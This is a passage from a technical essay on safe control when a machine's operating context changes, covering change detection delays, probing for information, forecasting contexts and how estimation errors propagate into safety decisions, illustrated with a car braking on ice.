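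CASRL also benefits from a simplification. The dynamics change only at the start of an episode, and the program empties its stored transitions at exactly that moment, so it doesn't have to detect the change itself. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a related limitation, which is that CASRL infers the current regime but doesn't forecast the next one. The paper proposes predicting how the latent context will evolve and tightening the safety constraints ahead of time. That should help where contexts follow a pattern, but a forecast has little to work with when conditions change without warning.

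Newer sequence models with long memories also need a way to determine what to forget. In the systems that Run and Ding survey, the weights are frozen during use and the models adapt only through a context window of limited size, so the procedure for selecting which transitions enter the window serves the same purpose as a hazard rate or a look-back length. A longer window holds more evidence about the current regime only if the regime has lasted that long. Run and Ding recommend testing how fast such agents recover after a shift and how sensitive they are to stale data, because a good average score can hide both kinds of failure.

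### Choosing a representation

The right choice depends mostly on whether the designer can list the regimes and whether the context drifts or jumps.

| Representation | What the controller stores | Suits | After an abrupt change | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime filter | One probability per regime | A short list of regimes that may return | Recovers within a few readings | Hazard rate |
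| IMM | The same, plus a mean and covariance per regime | Quantities such as speed that carry over between regimes | Recovers within a few readings | Switching matrix |
| Run-length posterior | A probability and a data summary per run length | New regimes that nobody can list | Recovers, then relearns from the prior | Hazard function |
| Single Gaussian | A mean and covariance | Slow drift | Slides through values that may never occur | Process noise |
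| Mixture or particles | Weighted Gaussians or samples | Posteriors with several peaks | Recovers if some candidate lies near the new value | Share of candidates renewed |
| Membership set | A region of possible values | Constant or slowly drifting contexts with a known noise bound | Can exclude the truth until it empties | Inflation margin or window |
| Model bank | Recent errors of each candidate | Listed regimes of unknown frequency | Best model changes after about half a window | Window length and tolerance |
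| Learned encoder | A vector or a distribution over vectors | Systems without usable equations | Depends on whether training included such changes | Training tasks |

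## Estimating how long a change stays hidden, and shortening that time

With a hazard rate of 0.01, the car's filter needs three average readings to recognise ice. Better software can't eliminate this delay, because each reading contains limited evidence and some readings on dry road look just like readings on ice. The theory of quickest change detection gives the shortest delay any detector can achieve at a given false-alarm rate.

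### The shortest possible delay

Every detector becomes faster if its designer accepts more false alarms. A fair comparison therefore fixes γ, the average number of readings between false alarms on a road that hasn't changed. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, formulated the problem of stopping as soon as possible after a change and proposed simple rules that are close to optimal when false alarms are rare. Much of his early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. For large γ, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

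ln γ / D(P₁ ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the distribution of readings before the change and P₁ the distribution afterwards. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

D(P₁ ‖ P₀) = ∫ p₁(y) ln [p₁(y) / p₀(y)] dy

This is the average evidence, in nats, that one reading gives for the change once it has happened. *Locally adaptive estimation methods with application to univariate time series* (Elagin, 2008) lists it as (θ − θ′)²/(2σ²) for two Gaussians with the same noise σ and means θ and θ′. For dry road and ice, it is 0.6²/(2 × 0.3²) = 2 nats, the figure from the regime filter.

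*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in generated text, explains the formula as a budget. To keep false alarms γ readings apart, a detector must gather ln γ nats of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each reading adds D nats on average.

| False alarms at most once per | γ (readings) | ln γ | Shortest average delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
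| minute | 600 | 6.4 nats | 3.2 readings | 6.4 m |
| hour | 36,000 | 10.5 nats | 5.2 readings | 10.5 m |
| 1,000 hours | 36 million | 17.4 nats | 8.7 readings | 17.4 m |

Because the delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, making them 60,000 times rarer adds only 11 m of travel. Doubling the noise has a much larger effect because it cuts the evidence per reading to a quarter, which makes every delay in the table four times as long.

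The theorem assumes the standard model that *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes, in which the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* makes the same assumptions but uses the average delay when no alarm has come before the change. This is a milder measure than Lorden's, which assumes the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable readings beforehand. If the car's sensor errors persist from one reading to the next, ten readings contain less than 20 nats and the real delay is longer than the table suggests.

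### CUSUM

The classic detector, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), stores only one number. Page introduced it for quality control and, according to *Quickest Change Detection*, wanted a scheme that was easy to implement and performed well rather than one that was provably optimal. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) reports that CUSUM is nevertheless optimal, solving Lorden's problem exactly for every γ, as long as the distributions before and after the change are both known.

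1. Start with a total S of zero.
2. For each reading y, compute the evidence for the change, ln [p₁(y)/p₀(y)].
3. Add it to S. If the result is negative, set S back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when S reaches a threshold b.

The reset in step 3 does the same job as the hazard rate, because it keeps the total from falling below zero, however long the road has been dry. At any moment, S is the evidence for ice summed from whichever past reading gives the largest total.

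*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that a threshold of b = ln γ is enough to meet the false-alarm limit. For one false alarm an hour, that is 10.5 nats. If each icy reading adds the average 2 nats, the total passes this threshold at the sixth reading, 12 m onto the ice. The threshold is slightly higher than necessary. By a standard approximation, about 8.9 nats gives one false alarm an hour, with an average delay of 5.1 readings. Individual delays vary by about two readings either way.

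CUSUM also requires the designer to specify the new regime in advance. If the designer prepares only for ice, the total wanders on gravel at 0.5, as the regime filter's belief did. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) handles an unknown new regime by shifting the old distribution by the smallest change worth detecting. For the car, a shift of 0.3 means testing 0.8 against 0.5. Gravel then adds 0.5 nats per reading on average instead of zero, and ice adds 1.5 instead of 2, so at the same threshold the alarm for ice takes about a third longer.

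The old regime may also be less uniform than the theory assumes. Guo and Su monitored the errors of programs that predict where other road users will go. Even in ordinary traffic, the errors fell into a low group and a high group, and the high group made up 5.9% to 42.3% of the total, depending on the program and data set. No fixed threshold works well for both groups, so their detector estimates the current group and adjusts its threshold. They report shorter delays and fewer false alarms than with non-adaptive detectors. But their method infers the group from the same error it tests for a change, and a real change can at first look like a move into harder traffic.

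### From delay to distance

At 20 m/s and ten readings a second, three readings are 6 m of travel and fifty are 100 m. During that time the car still acts on the dry-road model. If it takes T seconds to recognise the ice and then brakes fully, it stops before the obstacle only if

vT + v²/(2μg) ≤ 60 m

with μ = 0.2. Each delay therefore has a highest safe speed.

| Readings before the car brakes | Distance covered at 20 m/s | Highest speed that still allows a stop in 60 m |
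|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 15.3 m/s |
| 3 | 6 m | 14.8 m/s |
| 6 | 12 m | 14.2 m/s |
| 50 | 100 m | 8.4 m/s |

For a safety engineer, it often makes more sense to start with the longest delay that is safe. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) takes this approach, fixing the permitted delay and then minimising false alarms. At 15 m/s, the car needs 57.3 m to stop on ice, which leaves 2.7 m, or 1.8 readings, for detection. The formula then gives a false alarm about every 3.5 seconds. At 14 m/s, there is room for 7.2 readings and false alarms come about two days apart, so driving 1 m/s slower makes the detector usable. These are average delays, though, so a careful designer would leave room for slower cases.

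### Evidence depends on the action

Friction readings are less informative when the car's speed is constant, which the example has ignored so far. Friction limits the force a tyre can transmit, but a car at constant speed needs only enough force to overcome drag, which is far below the limit even on ice. The car therefore moves almost identically on both surfaces. We can model this by raising the noise in the friction reading from 0.3 to 3 while the speed is constant. This tenfold increase divides the evidence by a hundred, to 0.02 nats per reading.

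With h = 0.01, the hazard step now pulls the belief towards 50% about as strongly as the readings pull it away. After a long stretch of average dry readings, the belief in ice stays near 29%. Once the car is on ice, average readings take the belief past 50% only at the 31st reading. By then the car has travelled 62 m, and the obstacle was only 60 m away. The belief eventually levels off at only 71%. Real readings scatter around the average, so on dry road the belief in ice is above 50% about a fifth of the time. A controller that acts on the best guess would often be wrong on either surface.

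CUSUM doesn't avoid this problem. For one false alarm an hour, the delay formula gives 525 readings, which overstates the delay because the theorem applies in the limit of very rare false alarms. A closer approximation gives about 280 readings, which is still 560 m.

Now suppose the car brakes and measures its deceleration with a noise of 1 m/s². Ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2 allows a deceleration of at most 1.96 m/s².

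| Braking demand | Deceleration on dry road | Deceleration on ice | Evidence per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 | 1.96 | 0.14 nats |
| 4 m/s² | 4 | 1.96 | 2.1 nats |
| 6 m/s² | 6 | 1.96 | 8.2 nats |

In this simple model, a driver who never brakes harder than 1.96 m/s² can't detect ice, however long they drive. Real tyres slip a little under any load, so in practice gentle braking does provide some information.

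### Identifiability and excitation

Two contexts are identifiable if the available observations can distinguish them. The braking table shows that this can depend on the action. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) also models changes that alter the data from only some actions. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) assumes that at least one action has a positive divergence for every possible new regime, and states that detection won't be efficient otherwise.

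Some contexts remain indistinguishable whatever the controller does. If the measured acceleration is motor gain times command divided by mass, doubling both gain and mass leaves it unchanged, so only their ratio can be identified. This is harmless when the safety quantity depends only on that ratio, but it matters if the mass also determines how hard the machine hits something.

Often a controller could identify a change, but its usual commands don't produce the data it needs. Suppose a 1 kg drone hovering on 9.81 N of thrust suddenly accelerates downward at 0.89 m/s². It may have picked up 100 g of payload, or a downdraught may be pushing it down with a force of 0.89 N. At constant thrust, no amount of data can distinguish the two. If the drone adds 5 N of thrust, it accelerates upward at 3.65 m/s² with the payload and at 4.11 m/s² in the downdraught.

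The same thing appears in the algebra. Write the acceleration as θ₁u + θ₂, where u is the thrust, θ₁ is one over the mass, and θ₂ collects gravity and wind. A least-squares fit over n readings has a unique solution only if

n Σ(u − ū)² > 0

where ū is the average thrust. With constant thrust the sum is zero. Control theorists call an input persistently exciting when it varies enough, in every stretch of some fixed length, to keep all the parameters identifiable. Good control works against this condition, because a controller that does its job well holds the drone steady and so stops producing informative data. If the payload changes later, the estimator may have little to go on.

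### Acting partly to learn

Dual control means choosing actions both to achieve the control goal and to gain information. In principle, the controller plans over its future beliefs. For each action, it evaluates the readings that might follow and how much better it could act after receiving them. This is the belief-based decision problem of a POMDP, and exact solutions are infeasible to compute for most machines. Practical versions include a reward for expected information or add a small test signal to the ordinary command.

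A simpler rule, which goes back to Chernoff, picks the action with the largest divergence between the regimes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, describes a version for when the new regime is unknown. The system estimates that regime from a sliding window of recent data and picks the most informative action for the estimate. Because the estimate may be wrong, the system picks an action at random at fixed times. The survey also notes that such rules can fall short when one action changes the effect of later ones. This is normal for a vehicle, since braking now leaves less speed for the next test.

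For the car, a 0.3-second pulse of braking at 4 m/s² produces three readings and about 6 nats of evidence. On dry road, it slows the car by 1.2 m/s and annoys the passengers. A pulse every three seconds leaves gaps of 2.7 seconds, or 54 m, in which the car collects almost no evidence. Regular probing therefore helps less with a sudden change than the evidence per reading suggests.

A probe can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. In a curve with a radius of 250 m, a car at 20 m/s needs 1.6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. On ice, that leaves only about 1.1 m/s² for braking, so a test braking at 4 m/s² would make the car slide. The designer must check that a probe is safe in the regime it is meant to detect, because a probe nearly always looks safe under the current best guess. A car can reasonably probe on a straight stretch with nothing ahead, and a warehouse robot can do so before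 it lifts its load.

Waiting also has risks, especially when the sensors are unreliable too. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) describes a robot with a loose wheel that can't tell whether it has misjudged its position or its wheels have stopped responding normally. In a simulated two-legged walker, hiding some sensor values reduced performance by 19% and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%, but doing both reduced it by 77%. This was one of the severe cases, as only about 13% of the paper's 120 configurations lost clearly more than the sum of the separate losses.

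They propose that the robot start probing when a combined score of prediction error and missing sensor information crosses a threshold. The models that produce the prediction error must stay frozen, since a model that keeps learning would adapt to the fault and hide it. In the combined test, the score averaged 0.496 after the disturbance, just under the upper threshold of 0.5, although it spiked well above that before the robot fell. These runs used an agent that didn't probe, so they show the problem but not how well probing solves it.

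### Identifying the context before the task

A machine that can pause before each task can run the experiment first. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) tested this on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven rotating arm has to keep a hinged pole upright. Before each trial, a random number generator selected one of two weights, or none, for the top of the pole. The learning algorithm SafeOpt then tuned one gain of the balancing controller without letting the pole drop.

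A classifier first uses a camera image of the weight to estimate the probability of each context, along with a bound on its error. The system accepts a context only if the probability minus the bound exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it runs an identification experiment. It balances the pole with a controller known to be safe for every weight, adds a chirp (an oscillation that sweeps through a range of frequencies), and compares the resulting motion with stored recordings from each context. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is the sum of the average similarities within each of two data sets, minus twice the average similarity between them. A value near zero means that the same context probably produced both.

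On the real pendulum, every identification experiment gave the right answer and the pole never dropped. A simulation of 1,000 trials measured the cost:

| Method | Failures | Experiment time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, ignoring the context | 55 | About 3.5 hours |
| Identification before every trial | 0 | Twice as long |
| Classifier first, identification when unsure | 0 | Somewhat less than twice |

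The method's results were better than the theorem guarantees. The guaranteed probability of success in a trial includes the classifier's acceptance threshold as a factor, so with the simulated threshold of 0.8 it is at most 80%. The conditions for the identification guarantee are also hard to meet. Baumann and Schön kept every 50th sample to get nearly independent data. If the simulated runs of 2,500 samples used the same spacing, only 50 samples remained. With 50 samples, their formula requires a separation between contexts of more than 2, the largest value the measure can take, unless the designer accepts a failure rate above 60%.

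The design works because the weight is constant throughout a trial and a controller that is safe for all weights was available from the start. Each simulated identification took 12.5 seconds. A car at 20 m/s covers 250 m in that time, so the method suits a robot arm that is about to lift something much better than a vehicle that has just driven onto ice.

### Forecasting the next context

A forecast can supply evidence before the first informative reading arrives. If the designer raises the hazard rate from 0.001 to 0.1 when a thermometer reads near freezing, the log-odds of ice start about 4.6 nats higher, and the filter detects ice at the second average reading instead of the fourth.

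*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* tests a learned version in a simulated motorway merge. The context covers traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. At the start of each episode, a network summarizes a short window of transitions as a context vector. A second network predicts the vectors for at least the next ten episodes, and conformal prediction places a region around each forecast, using recent forecast errors to set its size. A third network predicts a pessimistic value for the clearance to other vehicles. The safety filter then simulates candidate manoeuvres and keeps those that remain safe for the worst context in the region. If none do, it makes the vehicle brake in its lane.

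The study varied the probability that a context persists into the next episode. It trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with three random seeds each.

| Chance that the context persists | DQN collisions, without and with the method | PPO collisions, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.55% / 0.21% | 5.44% / 0.21% |
| 95% | 9.34% / 0.12% | 5.72% / 0.28% |
| 85% | 9.90% / 0.74% | 10.95% / 0.31% |
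| 70% | 18.83% / 0.20% | 16.21% / 0.21% |
| 50% | 19.12% / 0.95% | 16.56% / 0.20% |

Forecasting accounts for only a small part of this improvement. At 70% persistence, averaged over both algorithms, the collision rate was 17.52% with no safety layer, 6.72% with a fixed constraint and 2.74% with a constraint based on the current context. Adding the forecast lowered it to 2.03%, and adding the conformal region lowered it to 0.21%. One likely reason is that the switches are random. At 70% persistence, even the best single forecast, that the context will stay the same, is wrong for three episodes in ten, so allowing for several contexts helps more than predicting one.

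The safety theorem depends on the same allowance. It guarantees the clearance over the next n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that the true context lies outside the region and q is the chance that the clearance prediction is too optimistic at a given step. With α = 5%, q = 1% and n = 10, this gives 85%. When the true context lies outside the region, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the filter may approve a manoeuvre that is safe only in contexts inside the region. The region's size comes from recent errors, so it's most likely to be too small just after the pattern of changes shifts. Each context in the experiments lasted a whole episode, so they didn't test a change in the middle of one.

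For the car, a forecast that wrongly predicts ice makes the trip slower and less comfortable, because the raised hazard rate brings frequent false alarms. A forecast that wrongly predicts no ice makes the car travel farther before the filter detects the ice. If a warm thermometer reading lowers the hazard rate to one in a million and the car then reaches ice in the shade of a bridge, the filter needs seven average readings, or 14 m, instead of the three it needs at a hazard rate of 0.01. The delay is limited because the hazard rate was small but not zero.

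### Staying where the system can still adapt

If the delay can't be shortened, the controller can avoid situations in which it would be fatal. The speed limits for the car do this by leaving room for detection as well as braking. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies the idea to a learning agent whose recovery time can't be calculated from physics. The method predicts the distance A that the context vector will move over the next ten updates. It also uses training runs to estimate C, the size of change from which the agent usually recovers in time. When A/C exceeds 1, a shield accepts only actions with a lower predicted risk, and the agent's reward includes an extra penalty for risky actions.

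The test used DQN agents on the same merging task, with ten random seeds and a 50% chance that the context changed at each time step. A violation is a time step in an unsafe state.

| Variant | Violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a switch | Rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Highest rate in any 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
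| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

The shield lowers the overall rate of violations, but the experiment provides little evidence about recovery after a transition. Switches occur every two steps on average, so the 1,000 steps after any switch contain about 500 more switches, as Tomashevskiy partly acknowledges. Without a safety mechanism, the early and late rates are almost identical, so there is no visible burst of violations for a faster response to remove. The last column also conflicts with the paper's definitions. The highest rate in any 1,000 steps can't be lower than the average over the 1,000-step windows that follow switches, yet it is lower for two of the variants. For the early rate, the difference between using the shield alone and using both mechanisms is within the reported uncertainty. The study doesn't fully report how well the agents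 still performed the driving task.

This method also depends on a forecast. If the predictor forecasts no change, A stays small, the shield keeps its ordinary threshold, and the agent reaches an unexpected patch of ice without having taken extra precautions. A speed limit of 14.2 m/s wherever the view is 60 m needs no prediction, and it leaves room for a six-reading delay whenever the ice appears.

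## Tracing an error about the context to an error about safety

The harm from a wrong value of θ depends on the calculation that uses it. An error of 0.05 in the car's friction estimate changes its calculated stopping distance from 20 m/s by about 1.6 m on dry road, but by 20 to 34 m on ice.

A safety decision uses the context θ in two stages. The dynamics model uses it to predict where the machine will be, and the safety quantity turns that prediction into a clearance, a distance or a probability. When both stages are smooth, a designer can bound how much each one multiplies an error. These bounds work well for small errors, but a regime transition usually causes a large error.

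### How a prediction error grows

Suppose the controller plans a fixed sequence of actions. If we ignore noise, the real system follows s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k, θ). The prediction starts from the same state but uses the estimate θ̂, so it follows ŝ_{k+1} = f(ŝ_k, a_k, θ̂). Let e_k be the distance between ŝ_k and s_k.

The derivation uses two constants. L_θ is the most the next state can change per unit change in the context. L_s is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. A function for which this factor is finite is called Lipschitz, and *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines the constant for a dynamics model as the largest such factor over all pairs of states and all actions.

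After one step, the prediction is wrong by at most ε = L_θ |θ̂ − θ|. From then on, the model starts each step from a slightly wrong state and also applies the wrong context. The triangle inequality separates the two effects:

e_{k+1} ≤ ‖f(ŝ_k, a_k, θ̂) − f(s_k, a_k, θ̂)‖ + ‖f(s_k, a_k, θ̂) − f(s_k, a_k, θ)‖ ≤ L_s e_k + ε

Because e₀ = 0, applying this H times gives

e_H ≤ ε (1 + L_s + L_s² + … + L_s^(H−1)) = ε (L_s^H − 1) / (L_s − 1)

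or simply εH if L_s = 1. If the safety quantity h changes by at most L_h per unit of change in the state, the whole chain is

|h(ŝ_H) − h(s_H)| ≤ L_h · L_θ · |θ̂ − θ| · (L_s^H − 1) / (L_s − 1)

The last factor depends heavily on L_s:

| L_s | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | 1,164 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 187 | about 45,500 |

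*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the n-step error of models that predict probability distributions, also with a fixed action sequence. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L_s above 1 is normal for chaotic systems and for robots that make and break contact with objects. A model that predicts the state H steps ahead in one go avoids the repeated multiplication, but the paper acknowledges that this does not remove the difficulty, because the map from now to H steps ahead becomes harder to learn.

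These works mostly concern learned models, whose errors may partly cancel from one step to the next, but a wrong context tends to push every step in the same direction. If the car brakes fully on ice while its model is set for dry road, the predicted speed is 0.59 m/s too low after one step of 0.1 s. After 2 s, the model predicts that the car has travelled 24.3 m and slowed to 4.3 m/s, but it has actually travelled 36.1 m and is still moving at 16.1 m/s. If a metre and a metre per second count equally, L_s is about 1.05 here. The bound on the combined error is then 19.7, and the actual error is 16.6.

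Planning makes the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more an agent plans with a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. A planner designed to save time picks the latest braking point the dry-road model permits. That plan fails worst on ice of all the plans that look safe under the dry-road model.

The derivation also assumed fixed actions. With feedback, each command depends on the current state, so a controller that corrects deviations can bring the effective L_s below 1 and stop the error from growing. This works only if the controller's corrections point in the right direction.

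### Where the smooth bound stops helping

When the context is well measured, a small error in friction causes only a small error in stopping distance. Near μ = 0.8, the stopping distance v²/(2μg) changes by 32 m per unit of friction. After 50 dry readings, the Gaussian posterior has a standard deviation of 0.04, which corresponds to 1.3 m of stopping distance. A designer can add a few metres of margin and treat the estimate as exact.

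However, the slope isn't constant: it is 510 m per unit of friction at a friction of 0.2 and 2,039 m at 0.1. A bound that must hold over the whole range from 0.1 to 1.1 has to use the steepest slope. For a friction error of 0.6, it allows a stopping-distance error of up to 1,223 m, although the difference between dry road and ice is only 76.5 m. The bound is correct, but a car that kept that margin could never drive at 20 m/s.

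Tomashevskiy applies the same reasoning to the probability of a safety violation. If the dynamics and the safety cost are Lipschitz in the context, and the context changes by δ while the policy stays the same, the probability of a violation is at most α + Lδ, where α is the probability before the change and L measures sensitivity to the context. The paper only sketches the proof. If δ is small, the result supports the intuition that slow drift is manageable. After a jump, α + Lδ may exceed 1, in which case the bound is uninformative.

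For large changes, it's better to compute the safety quantity separately for each plausible context. We then have to combine the results into one decision, and some common shortcuts do this badly.

### An 8% chance of ice

After one average icy reading, the car's regime filter puts the probability of ice at 8%, with the obstacle 58 m ahead. A designer could turn this belief into a stopping distance from 20 m/s in four ways:

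| Rule | Calculation | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable friction | μ = 0.8 | 25.5 m |
| Mean friction | μ = 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.752 | 27.1 m |
| Expected distance | 0.92 × 25.5 m + 0.08 × 101.9 m | 31.6 m |
| 95th percentile | Distance that the car exceeds with at most 5% probability | 101.9 m |

Only the 95th-percentile rule makes the car brake. With 60 m of clear road, it allows a speed of at most 15.3 m/s, which is safe on ice. Under the other rules, the car appears to have about 30 m to spare, although the controller's own belief implies an 8% chance that the car cannot stop in time.

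The distance calculated from the mean friction is shorter than the expected distance because 1/μ is convex, so a drop in friction adds more distance than an equal rise removes. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that E[d(μ)] ≥ d(E[μ]) for any convex function d. Engineers often correct for curvature by adding half the second derivative times the variance. Here that adds 1.3 m and gives 28.4 m, which is still less than the expected 31.6 m. The correction relies on the shape of the curve near the mean of 0.752, and the value for ice is far from that.

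The car needs 25.5 m in most cases and 101.9 m in the rest, but never the expected 31.6 m. Whether it hits the obstacle depends only on which case is true, so even the exact expected distance is the wrong quantity for this decision.

The next table continues the calculation for a car that keeps its speed as more icy readings arrive.

| Icy readings | Belief in ice | Distance left | Most probable friction | Mean friction | Expected distance | 95th percentile |
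|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 58 m | 25.5 m | 27.1 m | 31.6 m | 101.9 m |
| 2 | 42% | 56 m | 25.5 m | 37.2 m | 57.6 m | 101.9 m |
| 3 | 84% | 54 m | 101.9 m | 68.9 m | 89.7 m | 101.9 m |

The rule with a 5% risk limit reacts after one reading, the rule based on expected distance after two, and the rules based on the mean friction and the most probable friction after three. All four rules use the same sensor data and the same filter, so reacting two readings earlier requires no extra hardware.

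At 20 m/s, braking after one reading instead of three doesn't prevent the crash, but it reduces the impact speed from 13.7 m/s to 13.1 m/s. At 15 m/s, full braking on ice takes 57.3 m. A car that brakes after one reading stops 1.2 m before the obstacle, while a car that waits for three hits it at 2.7 m/s.

The faster rule also reacts more often to noise. On dry road, a single reading below 0.27 is enough to raise the estimated probability of ice from its usual level to 5%. This happens about once in 25 readings, or every 2.5 s, whereas a single reading makes ice the most probable regime only about once every 2.6 minutes. Most of these alarms have no effect, because the rule triggers braking only when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance on ice. For example, an 8% chance of ice does not trigger braking when the road is clear for 150 m.

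A 5% limit amounts to treating a crash as 19 times as bad as unnecessary braking. Most people would choose a much larger ratio, which means a lower limit. But with this hazard rate, ordinary dry readings would often exceed a 1% limit, so a stricter limit also requires a lower hazard rate.

The percentile also jumps from 25.5 m when the belief in ice is 4.9% to 101.9 m when it is 5.1%. One alternative is to average the distance over the worst 5% of cases. At a belief of 4%, ice makes up four-fifths of those cases, so the average is 86.6 m. This average rises gradually with the belief in ice and exceeds 60 m once the belief passes 2.3%.

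### Two peaks replaced by one

A controller that keeps a variance as well as a mean can still underestimate the risk of ice. With an 8% probability of ice, the friction has a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.163. The car needs a friction of at least 0.35 to stop from 20 m/s in the remaining 58 m. Under a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, the probability of less friction is 0.7%, but under the original belief it is 8%. If the controller used the Gaussian, the 5% rule would let the car continue at full speed.

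The error can also overstate the danger. Suppose the belief in ice is 42% and the car is travelling at 12.8 m/s with 56 m left. Stopping in time takes a friction of only 0.15, so the car can stop on either surface. The matching Gaussian gives a 9% chance that it can't, because a single broad peak includes friction values lower than that of ice.

*Beyond Semantic Classes* (Borca-Tasciuc, Sharma and Djeumou, 2026) presents an estimator that keeps such peaks apart. It uses camera images to predict a surface's friction before the vehicle drives onto it. This is hard because dry asphalt and black ice can look alike, although their friction differs by roughly a factor of ten. The estimator works in four steps.

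1. When the vehicle crosses a patch of ground, it estimates the patch's physical parameters from the recorded motion. It stores the result as a Gaussian with mean m_i and covariance Σ_i, along with an embedding e_i, a list of numbers from an image network that describes the patch's appearance.
2. For a new patch with embedding e, it gives every stored patch a similarity score K_i = exp[γ (cos(e, e_i) − 1)], where γ controls how quickly the score falls as the patches look less alike.
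3. It divides the scores by their sum to get weights w_i and forms the mixture Σ w_i N(m_i, Σ_i).
4. It adds up the undivided scores to get the support M and computes ρ = M / (M + κ). The final belief is ρ times the mixture plus (1 − ρ) times a prior, which can come from a generative model.

The last step prevents a distant match from counting as strong evidence. Without it, the weights would sum to 1 even if no stored patch resembled the new one. The friction experiments with ice used γ = 400 and κ = 0.005. If the only stored patch has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the new one, its score is 0.018 and the history contributes 79% of the final belief. At a similarity of 0.98, the history contributes only 6% and the prior dominates. A small additional network adjusts the embeddings beforehand so that lighting and viewpoint affect the similarity less.

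Each stored Gaussian remains a separate component, so measurements from dry concrete and from ice on concrete form two peaks. The height of the ice peak depends on how many similar-looking patches were icy when the vehicle crossed them. If the vehicle has never driven over ice, its history produces no ice peak, and if it trained mostly on an ice rink, the peak is too high.

In a driving simulator, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that keeps one Gaussian for each material label. Concrete had a friction of about 0.95 when dry and 0.12 under ice. The baseline found the high peak but missed the low one, and it shifted its previously correct estimate for dirt to account for the icy measurements. When the researchers removed concrete from the list of labels, its measurements distorted the baseline's estimates for grass and dirt, while the mixture remained stable.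 The simulator supplied each local Gaussian directly, so these tests evaluate how the estimator combines measurements, not how well a vehicle can obtain them.

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues also tested how the two peaks matter for safety. They took a belief that the surface was either concrete or black ice and constructed a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. They drew friction values from each and simulated the trajectories with a nonlinear vehicle model. Every run began in the same state and followed the same fixed sequence of controls near an obstacle. More than 40% of the runs with friction values from the two-peaked belief ended in a collision, compared with fewer than 1% of those with values from the Gaussian.

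Fixing the controls isolates the effect of the representation, but it also means the percentages aren't crash rates for a working vehicle, which would replan and brake. The description omits the number of runs in the comparison and the weight of each peak.

The gap is surprisingly large. Suppose a belief about friction gives ice a 40% probability and one other surface the remaining 60%, and the vehicle crashes whenever friction is as low as on ice or lower. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 11% of its probability in that range, whatever the two friction values are. A result below 1% must therefore depend on something else, such as a crash that happens only in a narrow band of friction values or special treatment of very low draws. The Gaussian understates the risk here, as in the car example, but a designer shouldn't expect a factor of 40 in other systems.

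Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues' racing controller plans with the posterior mean at each point ahead, so it doesn't use the two peaks. They tested it on an oval track with an icy section, against a controller that relied on a prior they had deliberately biased towards concrete. Updating from experience cut the average time through the section from 9.3 to 8.1 s and the typical sideways error from 1.64 to 0.12 m. This is good evidence for learning from contact, but it doesn't show that a controller benefits from the mixture, since both controllers acted on single estimates. A mean can work well here because the vehicle crosses the same ice every lap, and the belief about that section narrows to one peak. For a real off-road vehicle, the researchers tested only predictions of recorded drives on grass, where the average position error over 2.5 s fell from 0.74 to 0.63 m.

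### When a command has the opposite effect

Friction changes how strongly the car responds to its brakes, but braking still slows it on every surface. Other changes reverse the effect of a command, as when a technician connects a motor backwards or a software update flips a sign convention.

Take a cart 10 m from a wall. The command a tells it to move a metres away from the wall, and its new distance is

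d′ = d + g·a

where the gain g is +1 if the motor works normally and −1 if it runs backwards. If both are equally likely, the mean gain is 0. A model with zero gain predicts that no command has any effect, which is false in both regimes.

The averaged model makes a safety filter ineffective. The barrier condition with α = 0.2 requires the cart to be at least 8 m from the wall after the next step. The averaged model predicts a distance of 10 m for every command, so every command passes the filter. If the controller then commands a 5 m move away from the wall and the motor is reversed, the cart moves toward the wall instead and ends up 5 m from it.

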